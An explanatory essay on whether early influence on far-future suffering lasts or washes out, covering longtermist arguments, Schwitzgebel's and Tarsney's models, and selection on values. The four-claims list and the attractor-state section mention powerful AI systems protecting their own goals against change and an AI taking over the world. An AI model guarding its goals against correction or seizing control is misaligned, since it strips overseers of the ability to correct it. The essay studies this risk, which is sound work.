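# Does early influence on future suffering last, or does it wash out?

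## What it means for early influence to wash out

An action's influence washes out if the difference we should expect it to make shrinks towards zero over time. Moral philosophers use the term in the debate over longtermism, the view that people today should take particular care that the far future goes well. A common objection is that almost nothing anyone does now will have foreseeable effects in a thousand or a million years, so people who want to do good should focus on nearer results. This objection is most serious for people whose main aim is to prevent vast suffering in the distant future.

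### A rule against suffering minds

Suppose some people alive today persuade the developers of an early powerful AI system to give it a rule against creating minds that suffer for the gain of others. They also persuade the leading states to write the rule into a treaty. The AI follows the rule, the states enforce it, and for some decades nobody runs factories, laboratories or simulations that depend on the suffering of artificial minds. Would this still make a difference in a million years?

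To judge whether the group's influence has lasted, one has to compare a world in which it succeeded with one in which it did nothing, and estimate how much suffering of this kind each is likely to contain. Suppose that a century after the treaty, the chance that civilisation exploits suffering minds on a large scale is 10 per cent with the group's work and 40 per cent without it. If a million years later the chance is 25 per cent in both worlds, the group's influence has washed out. This is true even if the text of the treaty survives, or if a rule with the same wording is in force at the time, provided the group's work did not make that rule more likely.

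David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define suffering risks (s-risks) as risks of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts" in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent such outcomes. "Significant" is relative to the future suffering that people could expect to influence, so a catastrophe without precedent on Earth might still fall short. An s-risk can also occur in a mostly happy future. In their example, an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings counts as one even if 10^35 happy beings live alongside them.

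The group's rule is a defence against one route to such an outcome. Althaus and Gloor argue that a powerful AI system with no concern for suffering in its goals would create suffering minds for even a slight benefit, perhaps as workers or inside scientific simulations. It would need no cruelty to do so. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, calls such cases "incidental", as against suffering that agents inflict on purpose or that arises without any agent's intervention, and makes a case for influencing AI early. It comes down to four claims:

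1. The long-term future may hold far more minds than have ever lived, and many of them could suffer.
2. AI systems able to use vast resources in pursuit of their goals will probably arrive this century, and those goals will do much to settle how much suffering there is.
3. A system that defeats its rivals and can protect its own goals has a strong incentive to protect them, so the goals may stay in force for a very long time.
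4. People alive now can affect which goals the first such systems have.

If all four hold, the group can reduce suffering in the distant future. People who raise the washing-out objection mainly deny the third claim, and to some extent the fourth. DiGiovanni accepts that the objection has force against plans to make small improvements that compound over time, since unpredictable events could halt the process or turn a good influence into a bad one.

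### Attractor states

The phrase "washing-out hypothesis" comes from Greaves and MacAskill. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), they called the hypothesis the most serious objection to their own view that the best choices open to people today are best mainly because of their effects on the very long run.

Some algebra from their paper shows what is at stake. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in expected value between two possible actions over the near future, which lasts t years, and let ΔL be the average yearly difference from then until some distant horizon T. The total difference is t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL. Suppose the near future lasts 100 years and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. The expected length of the far future is then about ten million years, or 100,000 times the near future, so ΔL needs to be only a hundred-thousandth of ΔS for the far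 future to count as much as the near one. The washing-out hypothesis is that ΔL is even smaller than this, because the difference between the two actions decays over time.

Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for many choices, such as whether to click one's fingers, but reject it for a person who looks for exceptions. Their method for finding exceptions relies mainly on attractor states, which are sets of conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it has entered them. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls about on the turf but stays put if it drops into a hole.

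Lasting influence of this kind requires at least two persistent states, one clearly better than another. The world must not yet be in any of them, but must have a fair chance of entering one soon. People must also be able to act now to change the odds of which state it enters. Such an action has lasting effects because the state itself lasts. DiGiovanni notes that people then need to predict only the fairly near events that push the world towards one state or another, not the million years that follow.

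*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a revision of the earlier paper, renamed attractor states "persistent states" and defined them by the expected time that the world stays in them. This loosens the idea slightly, since the expected time can be enormous even when an early exit is likely, if there is some chance of an immensely long stay. Besides extinction, their examples are a world that a superintelligent AI has taken over and a world in which a dictator hands power to an AI that shares his goals.

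Whether the group's influence on the rule against suffering minds lasts depends on which attractor states exist, meaning states that a world tends to stay in once it reaches them. One candidate is a world whose dominant AI systems keep the rule, check their successors for it and undo any breach. Another is a world whose dominant systems give no weight to the suffering of other minds. If both are attractor states and the group makes the better one likelier, its influence lasts. But societies may instead slide from keeping the rule to ignoring it and back again every few centuries, in which case the group's influence washes out. For the rule to last, something has to restore it whenever it slips; writing it down is not enough.

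### Three conditions for lasting influence

MacAskill later set out three conditions that an answer to the objection must show an effect meets, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The effect must be path dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. It must be extremely persistent, meaning that the difference an action makes will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, so that people can tell in advance whether it is for better or worse.

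An effect can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two. Suppose revulsion at the exploitation of artificial minds was about to sweep the leading states anyway, so that without the group the rule would have entered the treaty five years later in much the same words. The rule then lasts as long as civilisation does, and it does the good that everyone foresaw. But path dependence is missing, because the group only brought the rule forward by five years.

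In a different version, the rule would never have existed without the group, and it clearly spares minds from misery while it is in force. After 300 years the treaty lapses, and developers train a new generation of AI systems without the rule. The group may have done more good than any campaign before it, but it has no foreseeable influence on what happens afterwards. If civilisation lasts a billion years, even a rule that holds for a million covers only one thousandth of that time, which hardly looks like a meaningful fraction under the relative standard. A million years is a convenient test, but a rule could pass it and still have washed out over most of the future.

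Or the rule might exist only because of the group and stay in force forever, while nobody can say beforehand whether it will do good. Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, describe how a faction can extort concessions from a more compassionate rival by threatening to cause suffering. An AI system known to care about suffering minds might attract such threats, where an indifferent system would not. The treaty could also be badly drafted. Its definition of a mind, based on the science of its day, might leave out the kinds of mind that later suffer most, and give their exploitation a legal cover it would otherwise have lacked. If harms like these seem about as likely and as large as the benefits, the expected difference is zero, however long the rule lasts.

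In this last failure, unlike the lapse of a treaty, the effect continues, but nobody could have foreseen its direction. An action's value ex post depends on what actually follows from it, and its value ex ante depends on what one could reasonably expect when choosing it. Greaves and MacAskill regard the ex post version of the washing-out claim as certainly false, since even a decision about when to cross the road affects which people later come to exist. The treaty conference would also change who met whom, so the population a million years on would consist of different people, though no one can say whether they would be happier. The dispute is therefore over the ex ante version, whether the expected effects wash out.

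In *The scope of longtermism*, which criticises how widely longtermists apply their view, Thorstad treats the two problems as separate factors. He uses "rapid diminution" for cases where the probability of a long-term impact falls quickly as the size of the impact grows. If the possible impacts of an act follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and astronomical impacts add almost nothing to the act's expected value. He supports rapid diminution by appealing to "persistence skepticism", the view that most actions make no large and lasting impact on the long-term future. He uses "washing out" for the other factor, and remarks that if trivial acts did have extreme consequences, that might be an extreme form of washing out. Greaves and MacAskill use the term more broadly, so that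 it covers both problems, since the expected difference shrinks in both.

Keeping an effect from vanishing requires some mechanism that holds it in place. That mechanism doesn't help if we don't know whether the effect is good or bad, and a very durable rule that might be harmful is arguably worse than one that doesn't last. DiGiovanni concedes that even if persistent states exist, it may be very hard to tell which of them are more prone to s-risks.

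### Four causes of erasure

Early influence can fade because societies change, and Forethought's essay lists what has kept them changing so far. People die, and they cannot determine the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably represent them after death. New technologies, natural disasters, leaders' mistakes, rebellions and rival countries also cause change. Most of these causes fall under random drift, competition or upheaval. A fourth kind of cause, reflection, works through argument.

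Early influence can wash out through value drift, a change in what agents or societies value that their earlier selves would not have endorsed. Copying errors alone can cause it. Each generation of officials may read the word "suffer" in a rule slightly differently from the last, and each new AI system may learn the rule from examples that its predecessor chose. After ten thousand small misreadings, the rule may permit what its writers meant to forbid, although nobody ever argued against it. MacAskill suggests that the US Founding Fathers have done fairly well at avoiding this, since their liberal values have lasted over 250 years in modified but recognisable form. To last a million years, values would have to survive four thousand times as long.

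Competition and selection work differently because the direction of change is not random. Selection is the spread of some values at the expense of others because their holders grow, win or copy themselves faster. Whoever keeps the rule gives up whatever suffering minds could have produced. If that loss is more than trivial, a rival who ignores the rule may grow slightly faster and eventually own almost everything, even if the rule's supporters never waver and copy their values perfectly. Values can also lose by force. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

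Reflection means changing one's values through argument, evidence and careful thought. Later agents might study the rule, conclude that it was too strict or too narrow, and replace it. This need not be value drift, because the group might have agreed after hearing the reasons, and some of its members would call the result a success. Reflection can also erase the group's influence without changing the rule. If agents with different starting points all arrive at the rule after enough thought, the group was only the first to adopt it, and the outcome is not path dependent.

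Upheaval erases a rule suddenly. A war, revolution, natural disaster or disruptive technology destroys the institutions that maintained the rule, often for reasons unrelated to its content. The treaty ends when the states that signed it cease to exist, and the AI system's instructions are lost when the last machine storing them is destroyed.

MacAskill thinks the future could be stable even though the past was in flux, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it drops into a slot. He expects new technology to weaken most of the forces on his list.

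Philosophers usually treat human extinction as an exception to washing out, because an extinct species has no values left to drift, compete or be reconsidered, and almost no chance of evolving again. Preventing extinction therefore affects whether a civilisation exists at all, for as long as one could have lasted.

MacAskill has doubts even here. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. If both chances are 50 per cent, there is only a one in four chance that the region stays empty. Preventing extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less than it first appeared, provided the replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants. He adds that people who believe only extinction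 has lasting effects cannot use that belief to justify work against an AI takeover, because an AI civilisation would probably keep growing. To think a takeover would be bad in the long term, they must believe that who controls the future makes a lasting and foreseeable difference to its quality.

People who give priority to suffering also need that premise, because the exemption for extinction does little for them. Althaus and Gloor stress that preventing extinction makes a populated future more likely without reliably reducing the suffering in it. Greaves and colleagues grant that extinction might not be so terrible on moral views that give extra weight to bad lives. They advise people with such views to work on the values of AI systems instead, because those systems may hold great influence and may outlast any particular machine, since anyone can copy their code.

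## The argument that effects fade as time passes

Sceptics can argue that the group's influence will wash out without saying what will undo its rule against suffering minds. They need only claim that something might undo it in any given century, and that many centuries lie ahead. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, later accepted by the journal *Utilitas*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) concludes that we have no good reason to expect anything we do now to have more than a negligible good influence on the world a billion years from now.

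### Small chances of loss compound

In his Negligibility Argument, Schwitzgebel grants, for the sake of argument, that we can tell which actions are likelier to do good than harm, and asks how much of the good will last. His example is a donor who gives $100,000 to a fund for longtermist causes. He supposes that after a hundred years there is a 50 per cent chance that the gift still has the effects the donor hoped for, and a 50 per cent chance that other events have counteracted it or drowned it out. If the odds are the same in every later century, the chance that the effects last a billion years, or ten million centuries, is one in 2^10,000,000, a number more than three million digits long.

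He thinks his conclusion holds without such heavy losses. In a more generous version, he allows a 1 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates the risk of its own extinction and locks in good values. After that, the chance that extinction or anything else wipes out the donor's effect is only 1 per cent per million years. The chance that the effect then lasts a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. Multiplying this by the initial 1 per cent gives roughly one in 2.3 million, without accounting for whether the donor's money made any difference to begin with.

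He suggests comparing this with voting. In a simple election with ten million voters, one vote has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. A donor should be many orders of magnitude less confident of causing a trillion extra good lives after a billion years. Before anyone can have a trillion descendants, at least 999 billion other people must live, all with their own plans and all closer to that distant future than the donor.

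The generous version is weaker evidence for washing out than it looks, because the 0.004 per cent is what remains at the end of the billion years. An effect that faces a 1 per cent risk per million years lasts about 100 million years on average, or a tenth of that period. This would probably count as persistent under MacAskill's condition that an effect must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's span. Schwitzgebel's claim is only about what happens after the billion-year mark, and his figure supports it. But the figure gives no reason to think that a rule against suffering minds would have stopped mattering after ten million years.

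### Large impacts and their probabilities

Compounding losses are one reason to think that very large effects are very improbable. Thorstad's idea of rapid diminution covers this improbability, whatever its cause. An action's expected value is the sum of its possible impacts, each multiplied by its probability. If every tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by a factor of more than ten, each term in the sum is smaller than the last and the total stays modest. If the probability falls by a factor of ten or less, the terms don't shrink, and the total depends on the largest impact one is willing to consider.

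Schwitzgebel gives an example of each kind. Suppose the donor's gift has a one in a trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one in ten trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility then adds one expected life, so the gift is worth five lives if the number of possible lives stops at 10^16, and 39 if it stops at 10^50. Now suppose instead that the chance of a trillion extra lives is one in ten quadrillion, and that each tenfold increase in lives divides the chance by twenty. The gift is then worth 1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 and so on. This sum never exceeds 2/10,000 of a life, however many lives the donor imagines, so buying mosquito nets would do much more good.

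Nobody has measured which kind of sum describes a real action. Thorstad cites economic research finding that the most heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam were no poorer or less populated than other parts half a century later, although a few events, such as the African slave trade, may have had longer-lasting effects. This is some evidence that the effects of big shocks fade. But it covers decades and centuries rather than millions of years, and it comes from a period in which the world had not entered any of the attractor states that longtermists have in mind. If there is a fair chance of entering one soon, the possible impacts of some actions will cluster at an enormous size, and the bell curve in Thorstad's illustration won't fit them. He says that a bell curve isn't always the right model, and that some actions have a nontrivial chance of changing the future far more than they change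 the present. For those he argues instead that the good and bad possibilities largely cancel.

### Not knowing whether the effect is good

Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government or into the founder's chief opponent. Either crash could change history, but the driver has no idea which is more likely or which would be worse, so the two possibilities add almost nothing to the expected value of the trip. Thorstad thinks that someone with no evidence about an action's distant effects should treat gains and losses of the same size as equally likely, and that weak evidence should shift those probabilities only slightly. He argues only that the possible gains and losses will often largely cancel out.

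In his Cluelessness Argument, Schwitzgebel makes the stronger claim that we can't justifiably guess which of our actions are more likely to have good effects after a billion years. He supports it with two deliberately outrageous cases.

One is about leaving the planet to dolphins. Suppose that humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet in the process. Suppose also that a year of Earth with humans and other thriving species is worth X, a year with only the other species is worth X/100, and a year of the damaged planet is worth X/200. If humans destroy themselves in 10,000 years, the total over a billion years is about 5 million X. If they instead stop having children now and leave the planet to the other species, the total is 10 million X, so a longtermist should favour this peaceful exit.

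In the other case, someone starts a nuclear war to teach humanity caution. Suppose the war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it makes the survivors more cautious, and the risk of extinction per century falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving the 10,000 years is 13.3 per cent without the war and 14.0 per cent with it.

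Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend either course. He thinks it is easy to invent stories about the distant future and attach numbers to them, and that we have no good way to judge between the stories. The conclusions do depend heavily on the numbers chosen. In the dolphin case, if humanity had even a 1 per cent chance of surviving the whole billion years in good order, carrying on would be the better choice. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and answers that a gentler intelligent species might evolve if humans were gone. A longtermist could presumably answer that too, and the exchange could continue for a long time without anyone learning much about the distant future.

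Fragility alone doesn't establish Schwitzgebel's conclusion. If we thought an action had a 50.1 per cent chance of doing good and a 49.9 per cent chance of doing harm, that small difference would still matter a great deal with trillions of lives at stake. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests that our credences should balance exactly: for any amount x, the world is as likely to be better by x after a billion years as it is to be worse by x. This requires that nothing we know bears on the direction of the effect. That is hard to believe for a nuclear war, and it seems harder still for a rule against suffering minds, at least while the rule is in force and applies to the minds that suffer. Work to reduce suffering can backfire, as a later section describes, but that risk is a reason to lower one's estimate and doesn't by itself make it exactly zero.

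Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that if the universe lasts forever, almost every action has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, so their sum is undefined. Even a 0.1 per cent credence in such a universe makes the whole calculation undefined, because 0.1 per cent of an undefined quantity is also undefined. Longtermists can avoid this by ignoring everything after some date, such as the heat death of the universe. He replies that if ignorance justifies a cut-off there, it may justify a much earlier one. This is a serious problem for decision theory, but it applies equally to buying mosquito nets and to drafting a treaty for the next million years, so it doesn't show whether the effects of either will last.

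### Forecasts that get noisier with distance

Between knowing the direction of an effect and knowing nothing about it there are many degrees, and Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, built a model for them. An altruist receives a forecast of how much good an action will do in each future year. The forecast is right on average, but the further ahead the year, the more random error there is in the forecast. Before seeing it, the altruist expects the action to make no difference either way. The best estimate for year t is then

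forecast for year t ÷ (1 + f(t)/σ²),

where f(t) is the variance of the error at that distance and σ² is the variance of the altruist's prior beliefs about the action's value. When the error is small, the altruist can take the forecast nearly at face value. As it grows, the estimate shrinks towards zero, even though the altruist cares about all years equally.

The model's implications depend on how quickly the variance of the error grows. If it grows faster than linearly over time, a forecast of equal benefits every year forever has a finite total value, which a large enough near-term benefit can outweigh. If it grows linearly or more slowly, the total has no upper limit.

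Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses randomised trials in development economics to estimate how fast the noise in forecasts grows. It compares predictions of the trials' effects with what happened 1 to 20 years later, and finds that the noise grew roughly in proportion to time. Rethink Priorities extended this trend far into the future to find when the best estimate falls to a tenth and then a hundredth of the forecast. The report's summary gives 561 and 6,168 years, while its introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000.

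On the shorter pair of figures, a forecast of the same benefit every year for a billion years is worth only about as much as 1,000 years of certain benefit. On the longer pair, it is worth about as much as 2,800 years. This loss is still far smaller than under Schwitzgebel's halving, where the value after a billion years is practically nothing.

This extrapolates twenty years of data by a factor of up to fifty million, and Rethink Priorities warns that its estimates are highly uncertain and sensitive to the choice of model. Nobody can do much better at present, and Thorstad knows of no studies, outside narrow scientific fields, that check how accurately people predict events centuries or millennia ahead. The assumption that prediction error always grows with time may also be wrong, since attractor states could make the next hundred years harder to predict than the million after them. Webb's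 model fits ordinary good works better than attempts to determine which attractor state the world enters.

### Random events that cancel an effect

Christian Tarsney's model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022) is designed for this second kind of attempt. Tarsney imagines a funder with $1 million who can either spend it on public health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, or try to put the world into a better state that will last. In his worked example, the better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, so the money goes on preventing extinction, but he means the model to apply to improvements in values and institutions too.

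Sooner or later, something will happen that makes the funder's success or failure irrelevant. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. A negative event destroys the better state, such as the collapse of the treaty containing the rule against suffering minds. A positive event would have brought about the better state anyway, such as a later movement that would have won the same rule without the group's help. Both kinds end the group's effect, because afterward the world is as it would have been if the group had never existed.

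If such events arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The value of the attempt is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the probability of the better state, v(t) is how much better that state is in year t, and the integral runs from a thousand years from now until the universe or the planet can no longer support life. In suffering-focused work, v(t) would be the suffering that the better state prevents in year t, and the mathematics is otherwise the same.

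Tarsney considers two versions. In the steady-state version, humanity stays on Earth and v is constant, so the value is close to p × v ÷ r. He sets p at 2 × 10^−14, which he regards as far too pessimistic, and v at 600,000 units a year, where one unit is the value of the public health programme. The attempt is then worth more than the programme only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^−8, or one nullifying event in 83 million years. In the cubic-growth version, people settle other stars in all directions at a constant speed, so v grows roughly with the cube of time. The attempt is then worth more if r is below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

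Schwitzgebel's halving every century gives an r of about 0.007, which is about fifty times too high even for the more lenient version. His other rate, 1 per cent per million years, is just low enough for both versions. The two philosophers both use exponential decay but reach different conclusions, partly because Tarsney asks whether the total effect over all future years exceeds that of a modest programme now, while Schwitzgebel asks what is left after a billion years.

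Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if one is willing to maximise expected value. Even someone who gives settling the stars only a one in a thousand chance, and gives a further one in a thousand chance to r being one in a million or lower, should value the attempt at 47 times the public health programme. But he is uneasy about this result, because the advantage may depend on a string of assumptions whose joint probability is 10^−18 or less. He also warns that r may well be higher for changes to values and institutions than for preventing extinction, since people can more easily reverse such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. A higher r would weaken the case for the group's plan, which consists entirely of such changes.

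### When nobody knows the rate

An effect's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something wipes it out, given that it has lasted until then. Schwitzgebel's calculations and Tarsney's basic models both use a constant hazard rate. Tarsney does so because his model starts a thousand years from now, when any unusually dangerous period may be over, and because he doubts that risk will keep falling after that. He notes that hardly anyone a century ago imagined the dangers that worry people most today.

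Schwitzgebel relied on the same kind of assumption in an earlier blog post, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and disputes. He wrote that "all or most or at least many future generations" will face a substantial risk of extinction, perhaps 1 per cent per century or more, and that humanity can't survive such a risk for a million years. He is right if the risk is 1 per cent in every century, since the chance of surviving would be about 2 in 10^44. But if the risk stayed that high for only fifty centuries and then almost vanished, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

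Even a rate that never changes doesn't produce steady exponential decay if we are unsure what it is. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the group's influence will have an even chance of disappearing in each century, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a hazard rate of one in a billion per year. The chance that the influence is still there after t years is

0.99 × 2^(−t/100) + 0.01 × e^(−t/1,000,000,000).

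| Time passed | Survival if halving is certain | Survival with 1% credence in the low rate | Chance that the low rate is true, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 50% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1 million years | under 1 in 10^3,000 | 1.0% | nearly 100% |
| 1 billion years | under 1 in 10^3,000,000 | 0.37% | nearly 100% |

The two views hardly differ for the first few centuries. After that, the term for halving almost disappears, leaving only the 1 per cent credence in the low rate, which itself shrinks by a factor of e over a billion years, to 0.37 per cent. The last column shows why. An effect that faced even odds of destruction every century would be very unlikely to last a thousand years, so if an effect does last that long, its survival is strong evidence that the rate was low all along. Tarsney notes in a footnote that, more generally, when we don't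 know the rate, the discount we should apply to later and later times approaches the one implied by the lowest possible rate.

The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival under each rate and then average those chances. In this example, averaging the rates first gives about 0.7 per cent per year, almost the same as the rate for halving every century. Applying that rate for the whole billion years would wrongly imply that the influence had certainly gone.

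The example shows that a sceptic who thinks the expected effect is negligible has to argue that a very low hazard rate is almost impossible, not just that a high one is likely. It doesn't show that anyone's influence will last, since the influence in the example most probably disappears within a few centuries.

### What Schwitzgebel can answer

He can reply that the 0.37 per cent comes entirely from an arbitrary choice to give 1 per cent credence to a rate of one in a billion per year. His own generous version also gives 1 per cent credence to a low rate, but that rate is ten times higher, at one in a hundred million per year. That one change cuts the chance that the influence survives a billion years from 0.37 per cent to about 0.00004 per cent. So whoever defends lasting influence must give a reason for taking a rate of one in a billion seriously, and a reason for giving it a credence of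 1 per cent rather than one in a trillion. They would have to point to something that stops the usual causes of change, such as a single stable world power or a way of copying values without error.

Schwitzgebel considers a similar case, a rigid system of world government that uses AI to keep today's values in force for a billion years. He doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it is less likely than the settlement of other stars. A very inflexible system might raise the risk of extinction by failing to cope with problems nobody foresaw. And if later generations have the creativity and intelligence that longtermists hope to preserve, he thinks it unlikely that we could bind them to our values forever.

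The second of these doubts is about later generations who are free to change their minds. It has less force against futures in which the most powerful agents lack the qualities longtermists admire, which are the futures that people worried about vast suffering fear most. Schwitzgebel also concedes that his finite arguments depend on the facts. If some action could obliterate the Earth, he would accept that it had a good chance of making the next billion years much worse. He therefore allows that some changes can be practically permanent, but denies that we have good reason to think the changes longtermists recommend would be.

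He also argues that distant effects may not be worth thinking about even if they are slightly positive in expectation. Reasoning about the next billion years takes effort, invites overconfidence and may encourage people to rationalise what they already wanted to do. If the benefit of getting the answer right is a quadrillionth of a life, he says, it may not be worth a millisecond of thought. This is persuasive if the expected benefit is that small, but the argument about hazard rates leaves open whether it is.

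He still doesn't recommend ignoring the future. He thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad on balance over the next thousand years, and that the dangers of AI and climate change deserve attention for their possible effects in six hundred years. He believes that somewhere between a thousand and a billion years, an action's foreseeable effects are lost among the unforeseeable ones, and he suggests ten thousand, a million or ten million years without choosing between them. On this view the group would still have a good reason to work for its rule. Even if the rule's influence has only an even chance of surviving each century, it lasts about 144 years on average, and it could spare a great many artificial minds in that time. But the group couldn't justify the work by the suffering it might prevent over a billion years, which is when most people who prioritize s-risks think most of the suffering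 would occur.

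## The argument that competition will replace today's values

Schwitzgebel treats the loss of early influence as an accident that could happen in any century. Other writers expect influence to fade for a more systematic reason, because some values help their holders grow and others hold them back. If keeping the rule against suffering minds put its holders at even a slight disadvantage, that would count against the rule in every generation.

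### How selection differs from drift

If half of a population of AI systems follows the rule, and luck alone determines how many copies each system leaves, the share that follows the rule will drift up and down until one side dies out. The expected share stays at one half, because following the rule doesn't affect how many copies a system leaves. If the group's campaign had raised the starting share to 60 per cent, the expected share would stay at 60 per cent. Nobody could predict which side would survive, but the campaign would have permanently raised the chance that it was the rule-followers.

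Copying errors do erase that difference, and the population ends up evenly divided whatever the group did. If one copy in a thousand switches sides, equally often in each direction, the expected lead over one half shrinks by 0.2 per cent per generation. After about 3,500 generations, a lead of ten percentage points has shrunk to a hundredth of a point.

Selection pushes the expected share in one direction, towards nothing or towards everything. Suppose the holders of value A multiply by a factor a in each generation, the holders of value B multiply by a factor b, and A starts with a share p of the population. After n generations, A's share is

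p·aⁿ ÷ (p·aⁿ + (1 − p)·bⁿ).

Only the ratio of a to b matters. Suppose A is the rule, and its holders start with half the population and grow 1 per cent less per generation than everyone else, so a/b is 0.99. After 500 generations, 0.99^500 is about 0.0066, and the rule's share is 0.0066 ÷ 1.0066, or about 0.65 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for two other starting shares.

| Generations | Start at 50% | Start at 60% | Start at 99% |
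|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.8% | 35.4% | 97.3% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.98% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.006% | 0.43% |

If a campaign raises the rule's share from 50 to 60 per cent, the ten-point gain shrinks to a third of a point after 500 generations and about 0.002 points after 1,000. A value that starts at 50 per cent falls below 1 per cent after 458 generations, and starting at 99 per cent only delays this to 915 generations.

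How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. For humans, 458 generations is more than 11,000 years. AI systems that copied themselves once a day would go through that many in 15 months. If the disadvantage were only 0.01 per cent per generation, the same fall would take about 46,000 generations, which is over a million years for humans and 126 years for these AI systems.

The formula assumes that the disadvantage never changes, that children and copies keep the values of their makers, and that neither side interferes with the other. It also assumes that we know the size of the disadvantage, which we don't. As with hazard rates, this uncertainty matters a great deal. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that keeping the rule is no disadvantage. After 1,000 generations, the campaign's ten-point gain then still has an expected size of about one point, 500 times what it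 would be if the 1 per cent disadvantage were certain. So the argument from selection is strongest against values that are certain to be a disadvantage, however small.

### What evolution might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described how such a process could remove nearly everything people care about while producing ever more complex and intelligent forms of life. He was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led from simple organisms to consciousness and civilisation, it will continue to lead somewhere good. He argues that the past record may be luck, since observers exist only on planets where evolution happened to produce them. Even if the rise of intelligence was inevitable, evolution need not continue in a direction we would like.

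Two scenarios illustrate this. In the first, people upload their minds by copying their brains into computers in enough detail for the copies to think as they did. The uploads find that they can save money by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to the rest. The result is a rich, technologically advanced society that may contain no conscious being to benefit from it. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but traits suited to unending, repetitive work spread, and humour, love, games and art disappear.

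We haven't seen this happen to humans, and Bostrom thinks that is because our instincts don't fit our circumstances. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, they would be queuing to donate sperm and eggs, and hardly anyone is. Some groups do come closer to the maximum, and he cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women have had nine children on average. But human reproduction is slow, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations, leaving people with money and time for things that don't help them reproduce. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers could then grow faster than any economy until the average income fell to subsistence, and anyone living at subsistence has nothing to spare for values that don't help them survive.

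Evolution sometimes rewards extravagance, such as the peacock's tail, which is useless except as a sign that the bird is fit enough to carry it. Play or art might survive among advanced minds for the same reason, but Bostrom doubts that we can count on it. He argues that uploaded minds may not need to attract mates, and that an auditor who inspects a mind directly could certify its qualities using fewer resources than any display. Some extravagant displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of property, also have little worth in themselves.

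A society could also give up its values before it fell behind its rivals. Bostrom notes that powers that expect to be outcompeted might scale back their costly activities in advance. A state that foresaw the outcome calculated in the table might drop the rule in the first generation rather than the five hundredth.

Bostrom says he doesn't know whether these scenarios are the default. He also thinks agents whose values make them less efficient might survive an open struggle. Unlike plants and animals competing for a niche, intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that their commitments are permanent. Some of the less efficient agents could strike a deal with the coalition that eventually wins, which would then have to protect them forever. Bostrom thinks this would be a risky and resource-intensive way to reach the same result as a single world order,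 which he considers the only thing that could control evolution.

More reliable copying would not solve the problem by itself. Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes a 2018 passage by the economist Robin Hanson about AI systems with "protected values". These values are kept in a small, separate part of the system, with spare copies and insulation from changes elsewhere. Hanson grants that such systems might drift much less than people do, but he still expects the population's values to drift because of competition and shifts in influence between agents. The formula shows how this could happen, since the rule's share collapses even though every holder passes it on perfectly.

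Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, uses an analogy to question whether today's moral trends will continue. He imagines a small mammal living 50 million years ago that can do science. It notices that mammals' tails have grown longer since the dinosaurs died out (a trend Tomasik made up) and predicts that they will keep growing. A person today who notices that deliberate cruelty has declined over a few centuries, and predicts that our distant descendants will be compassionate, may be making the same mistake. Tomasik thinks that our descendants will plausibly be as different from us as we are from those mammals, in their values as well as their bodies, and that anyone who claims "this time is different" has the burden of proof.

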